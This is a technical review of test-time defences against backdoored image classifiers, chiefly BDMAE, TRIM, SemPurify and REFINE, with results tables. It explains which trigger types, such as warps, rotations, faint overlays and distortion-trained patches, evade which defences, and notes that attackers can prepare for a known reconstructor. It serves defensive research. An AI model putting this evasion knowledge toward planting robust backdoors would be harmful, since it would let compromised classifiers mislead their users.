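The 25 restorations in the later stages take more computation than the 25 with random masks because the encoder processes more tokens. With a random mask, it processes 49 tokens. In a refinement round that hides 23 tokens, it processes the other 173, about three and a half times as many.

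Sun and colleagues used five groups of masks for both scores, but they found that two were enough for the image score because the SSIM maps from different groups look much alike. The label score benefits more from averaging because each mask contributes only a yes or a no.

### Clean images and clean models

Februus removes part of every image, even a clean one. BDMAE compares its token scores with preset thresholds, which it raises if necessary but never lowers. If no token reaches 0.4, it returns the image unchanged, so the defence does not affect the classifier's label.

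Sun and colleagues expect most clean images to come close to this case. The restorations should resemble the original, which keeps the image score low, and should get the same label, which keeps the label score low. Few tokens then qualify for refinement, and few or none exceed the thresholds. Any that do should mostly lie in parts of the image that have little effect on the label.

A trigger on an image sent to a clean model is harmless because the model never learned to respond to it. The image score may still be high at the trigger, but hiding the trigger does not change the label, so averaging the maps halves the score. The label should be right whether or not BDMAE replaces the trigger. The same applies when a backdoored classifier receives a triggered image from the target class. If the target class is "truck", hiding the trigger does not change the label because the picture shows a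 truck.

The reasoning is weaker for clean images that are hard to classify. Suppose the restorations are slightly blurred and the predicted label switches between "cat" and "dog". If 10 of the 25 restorations get a different label from the original, the label score averages 0.30 over the whole image, even though the image has no trigger. A token with that label score and an image score of 0.5 has a final score of 0.40, which is enough for replacement even before refinement. High image scores are most common where the masked autoencoder reproduces detail poorly, so BDMAE may replace the whiskers or ears that distinguish the two animals.

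## What BDMAE achieved in tests

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, photographs of 170 people from VGGFace2, and three subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet10, ImageNet50 and ImageNet100 contain the first 10, 50 and 100 ImageNet classes in alphabetical order. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training images.

The tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, whose images are 32 pixels wide, used a ResNet18 classifier trained from scratch and averaged 14 runs with different target labels or starting weights. The tests on the other datasets, whose images are 224 pixels wide, started from a pretrained ResNet50 and averaged six runs. The tests used two public masked autoencoders, Base with 12 encoder layers and Large with 24.

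### Small patches

The basic triggers were white or coloured squares one to three pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 15-pixel-wide icons, such as social media logos, on VGGFace2. The ImageNet tests used both coloured squares and icons. Each trigger covers less than 1% of the image. The table gives averages over all the patches tried on each dataset, with the Base figure before the Large one.

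| Dataset | CA without defence | CA with BDMAE | BA with BDMAE | ASR without defence | ASR with BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.5% / 92.7% | 90.8% / 91.1% | 99.0% | 0.9% / 0.8% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 98.2% / 98.4% | 95.3% / 96.0% | 98.6% | 0.9% / 0.9% |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5% | 91.3% / 92.9% | 92.0% / 91.8% | 100% | 1.6% / 2.2% |
| ImageNet10 | 89.5% | 79.9% / 83.9% | 81.1% / 83.7% | 89.2% | 4.8% / 3.9% |

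On CIFAR-10, BA was only 0.9% without the defence, so BDMAE restored the true label for about nine in ten triggered images. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. On photographs, it still disabled most triggers but reduced clean accuracy more. The Base model lowered it by over 20 points on ImageNet50 and ImageNet100.

With the Base model, accuracy on VGGFace2 and ImageNet10 was slightly higher for triggered images than for clean ones. Februus showed the same pattern on the same VGGFace2 classifiers, with a much larger gap. When an image has a trigger, the classifier's labels direct the refinement towards it and lower the scores of many content tokens. A clean image has no trigger to direct the refinement, so detail that the masked autoencoder restores badly is more likely to score above the threshold.

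BDMAE had little effect on classifiers without a backdoor, much as its design predicts. On CIFAR-10, the Base model lowered their accuracy from 93.8% to 93.1% on clean images and from 93.7% to 93.1% on images with a patch. BDMAE also worked on other networks, with some loss of performance. On VGGFace2, BA with the Base model was 88.1% for a ResNet18 and 84.5% for VGG-16, with attack success of 4.2% and 5.2%, respectively.

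### How the simpler defences compared

Sun and colleagues ran all the competing defences themselves. Their public code includes Februus but lists blurring, shrink-and-pad, PatchCleanser and DiffPure as still to be added, so other researchers cannot rerun those comparisons with this code alone.

PatchCleanser is a defence against adversarial patches. It covers part of the image with a rectangular mask, then adds a second mask at different positions. If the first mask hides the patch, moving the second should not change the predicted label. In these tests, the label often changed for unrelated reasons, so the check failed and PatchCleanser returned the majority label, which was usually the attacker's target. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried a variant that takes a vote over all the predictions when the labels disagree.

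| Defence | VGGFace2, CA / BA | ImageNet10, CA / BA |
|---|---|---|
| BDMAE, Large | 92.9% / 91.8% | 83.9% / 83.7% |
| Strong blur | 95.2% / 10.4% | 84.8% / 34.2% |
| Strong shrink-and-pad | 88.3% / 54.4% | 86.7% / 56.7% |
| PatchCleanser, original | 93.0% / 43.0% | 84.5% / 58.0% |
| PatchCleanser, variant | 50.7% / 94.7% | 62.0% / 80.8% |

Only BDMAE did well on both measures. But the blur was unlikely to work on these photographs, because Sun and colleagues used the same three-pixel window at every image size, and a three-pixel blur does little to a 15-pixel icon. They did scale the shrink-and-pad border with the image, from 4 or 8 pixels on small images to 28 or 56 on large ones. The blur lowered clean accuracy on VGGFace2 by only 0.3 points, so they could have used a stronger one, which might have done better.

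The strong blur almost matched BDMAE on GTSRB, where the triggers were at most three pixels wide, reaching a CA of 97.7% and a BA of 94.9%. Traffic signs have large, simple shapes that remain recognisable when blurred. BDMAE had a large advantage on CIFAR-10, whose images are much harder to recognise when blurred.

The effectiveness of shrink-and-pad depended heavily on the exact patch. Li and colleagues had found that shrinking CIFAR-10 images by four pixels cut the attack success rate of their corner squares to below 2%. With a border of the same size, Sun and colleagues measured an average success rate of 45.0% across patches, but the rate was only 3.1% for a white three-pixel square and 70.1% for a coloured one.

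DiffPure adds a little noise to the whole image, then removes it with a diffusion model. It was so slow that Sun and colleagues tested it on only 500 images, and on those it was much less effective than BDMAE. It often left the patch visible and changed facial features that the classifier needed to identify the person.

### What each score contributes

Sun and colleagues also ran BDMAE with only the image score and with only the label score. The table shows the results with the Base model, averaged over the six small patches.

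| Scores used | CIFAR-10, BA / ASR | GTSRB, BA / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Image score only | 84.9% / 7.8% | 86.5% / 10.4% |
| Label score only | 90.7% / 1.1% | 94.9% / 1.3% |
| Both | 90.8% / 0.9% | 95.3% / 0.9% |

The GTSRB figures come from the March 2023 version of the paper. In the October 2023 version, the GTSRB rows for the single scores repeat the Februus results, apparently because of a copying error.

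Against small patches, BDMAE relies almost entirely on the label score. The image score alone did worst on a single coloured pixel, leaving 20.0% attack success on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on GTSRB. It also had trouble with white squares. On GTSRB, a three-pixel white square still succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a coloured one.

On photographs, adding the image score could even do harm. The Large model on ImageNet50 gave these BAs for the four triggers that follow:

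| Trigger on ImageNet50 | Label score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| One coloured pixel | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Two-pixel coloured square | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| Second of the three icons | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| Third of the three icons | 78.7% | 74.2% |

Attack success was at most 1.4% in all eight cases, so the lower accuracy comes from damaged image content. This is because a 15-pixel icon fits into one to four tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, so many of the 25 random masks hide it completely and the label score alone is enough to locate it. The image score mainly adds false alarms where the masked autoencoder blurs fine detail.

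The image score becomes necessary when the trigger covers more tokens. The label score alone did badly on the seven-pixel checkerboard, even though that trigger covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. The combined method remained accurate at all the trigger sizes Sun and colleagues tried. A defender who knew that the trigger was tiny would do better without the image score, but a blind defender does not know the trigger's size.

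Raising the thresholds on difficult images limits the loss of BA. With the Base model and the two-pixel coloured square, BA rose from 70.8% to 80.8% on ImageNet10 and from 61.1% to 74.6% on ImageNet50. Attack success fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.4% on ImageNet10 and from 0.8% to 0.5% on ImageNet50. With the original thresholds, BDMAE had been replacing a lot of content unrelated to the trigger.

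Refinement mattered most for triggers with complicated shapes. In the examples that Sun and colleagues inspected, irregular curves and distant corner patterns at first scored only a little higher than the image content, but stood out clearly after ten rounds of refinement. Ten rounds were enough for the different triggers they tried.

### Irregular, scattered and faint triggers

Among the local triggers, the input-aware ones were the hardest for BDMAE:

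| Dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with Base | ASR with Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| GTSRB | 98.7% | 21.4% | 27.4% |

On CIFAR-10, BA for curve triggers was 81.8% with Base and 80.0% with Large, about ten points lower than for small patches. A random mask is unlikely to cover a whole curve that runs through many tokens, often in several pieces, so the label score gives little guidance at the start. BDMAE then has to find the pieces from the image score, and the connected masks used in refinement may cover one piece and miss another.

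The larger model did worse on both datasets, although it restores images better in general, possibly because a better model is also better at continuing a half-hidden line. If a mask leaves part of the curve visible, the model may redraw the rest. Sun and colleagues explain neither this result nor the difference between the datasets. On GTSRB the input-aware triggers were patches of colour, which may be harder to distinguish from the plain coloured areas of a traffic sign.

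Strong shrink-and-pad performed about as well against these triggers on CIFAR-10, with a BA of 80.6% and a lower attack success rate of 7.1%. On GTSRB, the attack success rate was 32.5%, higher than with either version of BDMAE.

The label-consistent trigger is a three-pixel checkerboard in each corner, and BDMAE removed most of these triggers. On GTSRB, between 93% and 94% of the triggered images got their true label, while clean accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.9% with Base and 94.8% with Large. On small images the four checkerboards touch 16 tokens, and a random mask has about a 1% chance of hiding them all. But the image score responds most strongly to patterns like checkerboards, and it scores each corner separately, so the distance between them does not matter. PatchCleanser, whose rectangular mask cannot cover four corners at once, left an attack success rate of 99.9% on GTSRB.

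However, a weak blur was enough to reduce this attack's success to 0.7% on CIFAR-10, with a BA of 92.3%, because averaging neighbouring pixels flattens a fine checkerboard. Good results against this attack are therefore weak evidence that a defence needs to locate the trigger.

Sun and colleagues' "Blended" trigger, a faint patch of noise 15 pixels wide in the lower right corner, produced BDMAE's clearest defeat by a simple method. The results on ImageNet10 were:

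| Defence | BA | ASR | Other wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 68.4% | 3.2% |
| BDMAE, Base | 68.0% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| BDMAE, Large | 73.1% | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| Strong blur | 73.6% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Weak shrink-and-pad | 83.3% | 4.8% | 11.9% |

The Large model trails weak shrink-and-pad by 10.2 points of BA. Of those points, 9.5 come from images that the classifier still gives the target label, so poor restoration explains very little of the gap. Shrink-and-pad does not need to find the noise, because resizing and moving the whole image stops the noise from matching the pattern that the classifier learned.

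BDMAE has to find the patch, and the image score gives only a weak signal for noise this faint. The label score should work better, since the patch touches at most four tokens. But the backdoor worked on only 68.4% of images. When a backdoor is this unreliable, small changes elsewhere in the image may change the label even while the trigger remains visible, giving clean tokens label scores almost as high as the trigger's.

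The single coloured pixel on ImageNet10 fits this explanation. Without a defence, the attack worked only 49.6% of the time. BDMAE reduced its success rate to 13.8% with the Base model and 10.9% with the Large model. Both rates are far higher than for the two-pixel square, which started at 90.4%, so what remains of a weak backdoor can be harder to remove. Using the label score alone with the Large model still left 11.8%, so the image score was not the main problem.

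### Re-tests by other researchers

Yu and colleagues compared BDMAE with their own method, SemPurify, using ResNet-34 classifiers and a poisoning rate of 5%. They tested on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The local triggers were random patterns, two pixels wide on the small images and nine on 256-pixel photographs. They also used PhysicalBA, a patch attack that applies physical-style transformations to its training images so that the trigger still works after such changes.

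| Dataset | Patch attack | BDMAE, CA / ASR | Shrink-and-pad, CA / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 87.0% / 0.7% | 58.0% / 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | PhysicalBA | 94.4% / 16.1% | 91.5% / 91.1% |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 97.5% / 0.3% | 41.8% / 3.3% |
| GTSRB | PhysicalBA | 97.0% / 0.3% | 43.9% / 3.0% |
| Imagenette | BadNets | 79.4% / 1.6% | 71.8% / 1.1% |
| Imagenette | PhysicalBA | 84.7% / 20.5% | 89.9% / 85.3% |

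The BadNets rows confirm the original results for ordinary patches, and they are persuasive because competitors reported them. On GTSRB, BDMAE's BA was 97.7%, almost five points higher than SemPurify's, and on CIFAR-10 the two methods were nearly equal.

The transformation-trained patches survived much more often on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, where BDMAE's BA was 77.9% and 70.7%. On GTSRB they were no harder to remove than ordinary patches, probably because the backdoor there was not much more robust than an ordinary one. The PhysicalBA classifier on CIFAR-10 must have learned to handle shrunken images, since shrink-and-pad cut its clean accuracy only to 91.5%, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary backdoored classifier. The PhysicalBA classifier on GTSRB shows no such tolerance.

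BDMAE did worse against backdoors that tolerated distortion. If it misses a few pixels of the trigger, or predicts a blurred copy of them, a fragile backdoor fails anyway, but a robust one may still work. An attacker can train a backdoor to tolerate distortion without knowing anything about masked autoencoders.

Yu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 40.3% on CIFAR-10 with BDMAE as the defense. That average includes three attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. For the two patch attacks alone, the average is 8.4%.

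On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, BDMAE took 0.21 seconds per Imagenette image, compared with 0.51 for SemPurify and 0.005 for shrink-and-pad. Despite its dozens of restorations, it was faster than all four diffusion-based methods in the comparison, two of which took more than 12 seconds.

BDMAE worked less well on models that take images as input and respond in text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) retested it on such models using BadNets patches. Attack success fell from 99.2% to 27.0% on images from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with captions, but only from 99.6% to 62.5% on the smaller Flickr8k. BDMAE was designed for classifiers, where a label either changes or stays the same. A caption can be reworded without changing its meaning, which probably makes the label score much less reliable.

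In the March 2023 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues claimed superior accuracy regardless of the trigger pattern, although they had considered only local triggers. They acknowledged this limitation in the October version, and in an August 2025 revision they narrowed both the title and the claim to local attacks. The narrower claim is still somewhat broad, because input-aware triggers and transformation-trained patches are also local, and they still succeeded between 10% and 27% of the time on most of the datasets tested.

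## Large and image-wide triggers

BDMAE can remove a small patch because the masked autoencoder predicts the content under it using only clean tokens. With an overlay, a reflection or a warp, every visible token contains part of the trigger, so the model predicts the hidden tokens from contaminated ones.

### Why replacing regions fails

Suppose an overlay uniformly raises the brightness of a plain sky from 100 to 130. The visible sky has a brightness of 130 whichever tokens the mask hides, so the masked autoencoder predicts 130 for the hidden sky too. The restoration matches the triggered image, so the image score stays low. The label score also stays low if the visible part of the overlay is enough to keep the backdoor active.

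A warp is even harder to find, because a good restoration continues the visible edges from their shifted positions.

Fine noise raises the image score because the masked autoencoder cannot predict it and fills the masked areas with smoother content. But the score rises across the whole image, and BDMAE raises its thresholds until at most 49 of the 196 tokens qualify for restoration. Even if it restored those 49 perfectly, noise spread evenly over the image would keep 75% of its energy, or 87% of its RMS amplitude.

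Yu and colleagues tested BDMAE against three image-wide triggers: faint noise at 20% opacity, a cartoon at 10% opacity, and WaNet's warp. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested BDMAE against a blended trigger, WaNet, and BATT, an attack triggered by rotating the image. The table gives attack success rates with BDMAE applied.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, Yu | CIFAR-10, *REFINE* | GTSRB, Yu | Imagenette, Yu | 50 ImageNet classes, *REFINE* |
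|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended (noise in Yu's tests) | 30.5% | 84.8% | 17.7% | 57.0% | 96.1% |
| Faint cartoon | 97.0% | – | 98.2% | 0.7% | – |
| WaNet | 57.3% | 99.9% | 14.6% | about 98% | 94.8% |
| Rotation | – | 100% | – | – | 100% |

The Imagenette figure for WaNet is derived from the average that Yu and colleagues report. The cartoon trigger on Imagenette is an exception, but that backdoor was fragile, since even shrink-and-pad cut its success rate to 2.5%. With BDMAE, the model classified only 42.7% of the triggered images correctly.

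BDMAE often fails on large and image-wide triggers because it barely changes the image. Yu and colleagues found an average SSIM of 0.99 between the original and purified images for WaNet, compared with 0.93 for images without an attack. BDMAE therefore seems to have changed the warped images less than the clean ones.

Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the whole image before running BDMAE if the trigger may cover all of it, but they leave this to future work. The transformation would have to break the trigger by itself, because BDMAE might not remove what was left.

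### TRIM: checking regions of any shape

TRIM also replaces regions, but their shapes follow the objects in the image, not a grid of tokens. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed it for black-box classifiers and for a wider range of triggers than small patches. It processes an image as follows:

1. Segment Anything, a public segmentation model, proposes regions from a regular grid of points. TRIM discards tiny regions and those that lie mostly inside others, and merges regions that overlap heavily.
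2. A pretrained network unrelated to the suspect classifier turns each region into a feature vector of length 1.
3. TRIM sets aside every region that covers more than 25% of the image, as a probable main object or background.
4. It compares each remaining vector with those of regions it has already judged. If the match is close enough, it reuses the earlier decision.
5. Otherwise, it inpaints that region alone and queries the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It stores the decision either way.
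6. It returns to the original image and inpaints all the suspicious regions in one pass.

TRIM inpaints large photographs with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For small images it uses a much simpler method, filling each pixel with a weighted average of its known neighbours.

The similarity of two feature vectors zᵢ and zⱼ in step 4 is

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = exp(−γ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

TRIM reuses a decision if κ exceeds 0.9. The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ = 1, for example, the vectors would need a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

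Reusing decisions saves a lot of work. After 1,000 images, TRIM inpainted only 10.2% of the candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. But reusing decisions can also repeat mistakes. In a test on photographs with a 24-pixel patch, clean accuracy was 79.1% without a defence, 73.1% with a similarity threshold of 0.95, and 24.9% with a threshold of 0.80. At the lower threshold, TRIM presumably treated harmless regions as triggers because they looked somewhat like regions it had marked before.

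#### When triggers interact

Because TRIM removes one candidate at a time, its success depends on how the parts of a trigger work together. Suppose an image contains two pieces, A and B:

| How the pieces act | Label after removing only A | Label after removing only B | Pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor needs both | changes | changes | A and B |
| Either is enough for the same target label | stays the same | stays the same | none |
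| They have different target labels, and A dominates | changes to B's target | stays the same | A |

TRIM can therefore easily find a trigger with many pieces if the backdoor needs all of them, but can miss it if any one piece is enough. An image-wide overlay is an extreme version of the second case if the rest of the overlay still activates the backdoor after TRIM inpaints any single region.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss weaker or interacting triggers. They expect stored decisions to help, because TRIM will recognise the dominant trigger in later images and can focus on the other regions. But as they describe the procedure, each check still uses an image containing the dominant trigger, so removing the weaker one would not change the label.

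The TRIM paper also describes the final step in two ways. In the main text, TRIM removes every suspicious region, but an appendix says that in realistic use it removes only the first trigger it detects. Either version would leave B in the image in the third case above.

#### What the tests found

The main tests used a ResNet-50 classifier and poisoned 10% of the training images.

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
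|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 87.2% | 97.2% → 3.3% |
| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 91.0% → 87.9% | 100% → 6.1% |
| Physical-style patch | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 84.5% | 100% → 4.7% |
| Label-consistent | CIFAR-10 | 92.0% → 82.5% | 99.0% → 1.2% |
| Dynamic patch | CIFAR-10 | 91.4% → 87.0% | 93.5% → 3.6% |
| Two separate triggers | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% → 84.1% | 91.6% → 3.5% |
| Distributed pieces | CIFAR-10 | 86.5% → 84.6% | 88.2% → 2.0% |
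| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 90.6% → 86.0% | 98.1% → 16.3% |
| VSSC, a visible semantic trigger that varies by image | ImageNet subset | 84.2% → 78.7% | 91.6% → 5.1% |

TRIM also worked when the attack used several target labels. On CIFAR-10, average attack success in the all-to-all tests fell from 88.1% to 4.6%. The tables do not give accuracy on backdoored images, so they do not show how often TRIM restored the true label.

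Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that average attack success across five attacks on the ImageNet subset fell from 78.5% to 5.1%. The 78.5% average includes a dynamic attack that succeeded only 10.5% of the time without a defence, while the other four averaged 95.5%.

All the triggers with a stated size in *Beyond Small Patches* were small, despite the title. The main comparison used triggers three pixels wide, including the one called "Blended". That name is therefore misleading, as it is in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses it for a three-pixel-wide patch at 20% opacity. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried triggers seven pixels wide on CIFAR-10, which cover at most 4.8% of the image. The 24-pixel-wide patch covers 0.9% of a photograph. They did not test warps, reflections or overlays that cover the whole image.

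Clean accuracy also rose unexpectedly in the seven-pixel test, from 83.4% without a defence to 85.5% with TRIM, while average attack success fell to 1.1%. For the BadNets model, clean accuracy rose by almost five points. Inpainting parts of clean images should rarely improve accuracy that much, and the paper does not explain the increase.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with the defences shrink-and-pad, ZIP and FLARE, but not with BDMAE. Their ImageNet subset appears to be Imagenette, which Yu and colleagues used to test BDMAE, so the results can be roughly compared. On ordinary patches, attack success was 6.0% with TRIM and 1.6% with BDMAE. On patches trained to survive physical-style changes, it was 5.2% with TRIM and 20.5% with BDMAE. The classifiers, patch sizes and poisoning rates differed, so only the second gap is large enough to suggest a real difference. TRIM may do better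 there because it removes a region that follows the patch's outline, which takes out the whole patch.

TRIM took about seven seconds per photograph in these tests. One Stable Diffusion run takes 5.87 seconds and a photograph yields about 50 regions, so checking every region this way would take about five minutes. The reported time is plausible only if TRIM checked most regions with a faster method or reused earlier decisions.

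### Redrawing the whole image

SemPurify redraws every pixel, so it does not need to locate the trigger. It blurs the input image and restores it with a text-to-image model, guided by tags and visual features taken from that input.

Yu and colleagues compared it with three other methods built on diffusion models. ZIP applies simple transformations such as blurring and then restores the lost detail. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* describes SampDetox as adding light noise to the whole image, then stronger noise where it suspects a visible trigger, before removing the noise. DataElixir purifies only images that it judges to be poisoned. These are the attack success rates:

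| Trigger | Dataset | ZIP | SampDetox | DataElixir | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Faint noise | GTSRB | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Faint noise | Imagenette | 4.6% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Faint cartoon | CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Faint cartoon | GTSRB | 11.6% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Faint cartoon | Imagenette | 15.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
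| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 14.5% | 7.2% | 56.1% | 5.7% |
| WaNet | Imagenette | 2.3% | about 16% | about 27% | 1.2% |

The two approximate figures again follow from reported averages. Most of these rates are far below BDMAE's, but some of the methods heavily damage the image. On GTSRB with WaNet, SampDetox reduced clean accuracy from 98.1% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10 with faint noise, ZIP restored the true label for only 58.1% of triggered images, compared with 82.8% for SemPurify.

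SemPurify's backdoored accuracy was between 77.5% and 84.6% for all nine combinations in the table. SemPurify's developers ran these tests themselves, so the results need independent confirmation, but they suggest that restoring the whole image can disable a trigger spread across it while preserving much of the content.

#### Why noise and warps behave differently

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens a fine overlay but does not return a shifted edge to its place. Three rows of six pixels show the difference. A three-pixel average treats them like this:

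```
                         before blurring            after blurring
flat area, fine noise    130  70 130  70 130  70     90 110  90 110  90 110
clean edge                 0   0   0 100 100 100      0   0  33  67 100 100
same edge, shifted         0   0   0   0 100 100      0   0   0  33  67 100
```

At the ends of the noisy row, the average includes the next pixel of the same pattern. After averaging, the noise deviates from 100 by 10 instead of 30. The shifted edge is softer but still one pixel too far to the right. If a generative model sharpens the edge there, it restores the warp along with the detail.

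The results on small images fit this account. With ZIP, WaNet succeeded more often than faint noise on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but less often on Imagenette. In the *REFINE* tests on 50 ImageNet classes, ZIP reduced WaNet's success to 0.8% but left the blended trigger at 93.0%. A possible explanation is that a diffusion model redraws the edges in a large photograph with small errors, which disturb the exact shifts that the backdoor recognises.

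An overlay's smoothness also affects whether it survives purification. The cartoon overlay was only half as opaque as the noise, but it survived ZIP and SemPurify more often on both GTSRB and Imagenette. The linear autoencoder likewise preserved a soft overlay better than fine detail.

SemPurify can also pass on part of the trigger through its guidance, because it extracts the visual features before blurring the image. In a separate test on Imagenette, the cartoon trigger succeeded 7.0% of the time when only the features guided the restoration and 0.3% when only the tags did. But the tags alone contain too little detail, and clean accuracy was 56.8%. With both features and tags, clean accuracy was 79.4% and the trigger succeeded 6.1% of the time.

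Rotation triggers defeated both kinds of reconstruction. In the *REFINE* tests, BATT, which uses rotation as its trigger, still succeeded about 99% of the time against ZIP on both datasets. A slightly rotated photograph still looks plausible, so a model trained to produce plausible images is unlikely to rotate it back.

#### Changing what the labels mean

Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that reconstruction defences have conflicting goals, since they must disrupt the trigger while preserving the features the classifier uses. Their defence, REFINE, avoids this conflict by reassigning the classifier's labels. For example, a U-Net (an autoencoder with skip connections) might have to redraw every frog so that the classifier outputs "ship", which a fixed table then translates back to "frog". Copying the input would give the wrong label, so the network has to change the image thoroughly.

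Without the reassigned labels, the U-Net left attack success at 99.5% for WaNet and 75.3% for the blended trigger. With them, both rates fell below 1%, and clean accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the undefended models. VIF's filter had failed in a similar way when it included skip connections. Redrawing the whole image is therefore not enough if the network can still copy the trigger. REFINE no longer tries to produce a faithful version of the image, so it is a reconstruction method only in a loose sense.

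### Attackers who expect a reconstructor

An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a trigger that the reconstructor tends to preserve, or train a backdoor that still works after reconstruction. Both properties mattered in the tests above, even though most of the attacks were not designed to evade these defences.

Research on adversarial examples provides direct evidence against autoencoders. In *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022), accuracy fell drastically when the attack took the autoencoder into account and the classifier received the autoencoder's output directly. The paper's purification method, which adjusts the image in steps, was more robust. These attacks targeted classifiers without backdoors, so the size of the drop may be different for backdoored classifiers.

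*DEFUSE* (2026) studies a related defence for image encoders. The defence reconstructs images with a generative model and treats poor reconstruction as a sign of a backdoor. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, fell to 0.78 when small adversarial changes made triggered images easier to reconstruct. Adding random noise raised it to 0.90. Mixing a few triggered images into the generative model's training data had little effect, perhaps because the model had already learned from other images what its output should look like.

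Chen, Shao and colleagues tested REFINE against an attacker who knew the method and simulated it while training the backdoored classifier. With REFINE applied, the attack still succeeded only 1.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on the ImageNet subset. Simulating REFINE also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 84.5% before any defence, compared with 91.7% for an ordinary backdoored model. The defender has an advantage because the attacker does not know which label assignment the defender will choose.

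Less of BDMAE is secret, since its masked autoencoder and settings are public, although its masks are random. Sun and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who designs the backdoor to evade it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not run such a test on TRIM, and neither did Yu and colleagues on SemPurify. The low attack success rates for these three defences were therefore measured against attackers who did not prepare for them.

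## How reconstruction error lowers accuracy on clean images

Most images that reach a classifier presumably carry no trigger, so any damage a reconstructor does to clean images affects nearly every user. The classifier learned from original images, but the reconstructor gives it versions that are blurred, resampled or contain details invented by a generative model. These changes can be enough to change the predicted label even when a person doesn't notice them.

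### How a small error changes a label

A classifier calculates a score for each class and returns the class with the highest one. The margin is the gap between the true class and its closest rival. Reconstruction shifts all the scores a little, and the label changes when the shift is larger than the margin. In this made-up example, a reconstructor has blurred a cat's ears and whiskers:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
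|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the original | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Score for the reconstruction | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

Reconstruction can blur an image of a cat enough that the classifier labels it "dog". If the classifier only had to tell cats from trucks, the same blur would do no harm. Adding classes makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the true class, so margins tend to shrink and the same reconstruction error lowers accuracy more.

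The size of the reconstruction error poorly predicts how much accuracy the classifier loses. Suppose a classifier detects stripes in a row of four pixels by adding the first and third brightness values and subtracting the other two, and labels the row striped if the result is above 20. The original row (120, 100, 120, 100) scores 40, so it counts as striped.

| Reconstruction | Squared error | Stripe score |
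|---|---|---|
| (110, 90, 110, 90), slightly darker | 400 | 40 |
| (110, 110, 110, 110), blurred | 400 | 0 |

Training a reconstructor only on squared error does not steer it toward the harmless darkening. A narrow code also tends to discard fine alternating detail first, as the linear autoencoder did. The 2017 autoencoder lowered clean accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 points, but it was reconstructing images of the ten digits, which have simple, distinct shapes.

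### BDMAE with 10, 50 and 100 classes

BDMAE keeps at least three quarters of the original tokens, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues report much worse results on their three ImageNet subsets. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

| Classes | Classifier | No defence | BDMAE, Base | BDMAE, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | backdoored | 89.5% | 79.9% | 83.9% |
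| 10 | clean | 89.8% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| 50 | backdoored | 84.0% | 61.7% | 72.6% |
| 50 | clean | 84.2% | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| 100 | backdoored | 82.3% | 59.0% | 69.5% |
| 100 | clean | 82.7% | 59.3% | 69.8% |

Reconstruction lowers accuracy about as much for classifiers without a backdoor as for those with one, so the backdoor does not cause the loss. Sun and colleagues write that BDMAE minimally affects clean models. This matches their results on small images, but with 100 classes the Base model lowers a clean classifier's accuracy by 23 points.

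Chen, Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran BDMAE on seven backdoored classifiers for each of two datasets. The method lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.9 to 15.0 points on 50 ImageNet classes.

The number of classes is only part of the explanation. The face classifiers distinguish 170 people in photographs of the same size, yet the Base model lowered their clean accuracy by only 4.2 points. They were 95.5% accurate without a defence, compared with 82.3% for the 100 ImageNet classes, so they probably had wider margins. Cropped faces may also contain less fine background texture for the masked autoencoder to reconstruct incorrectly.

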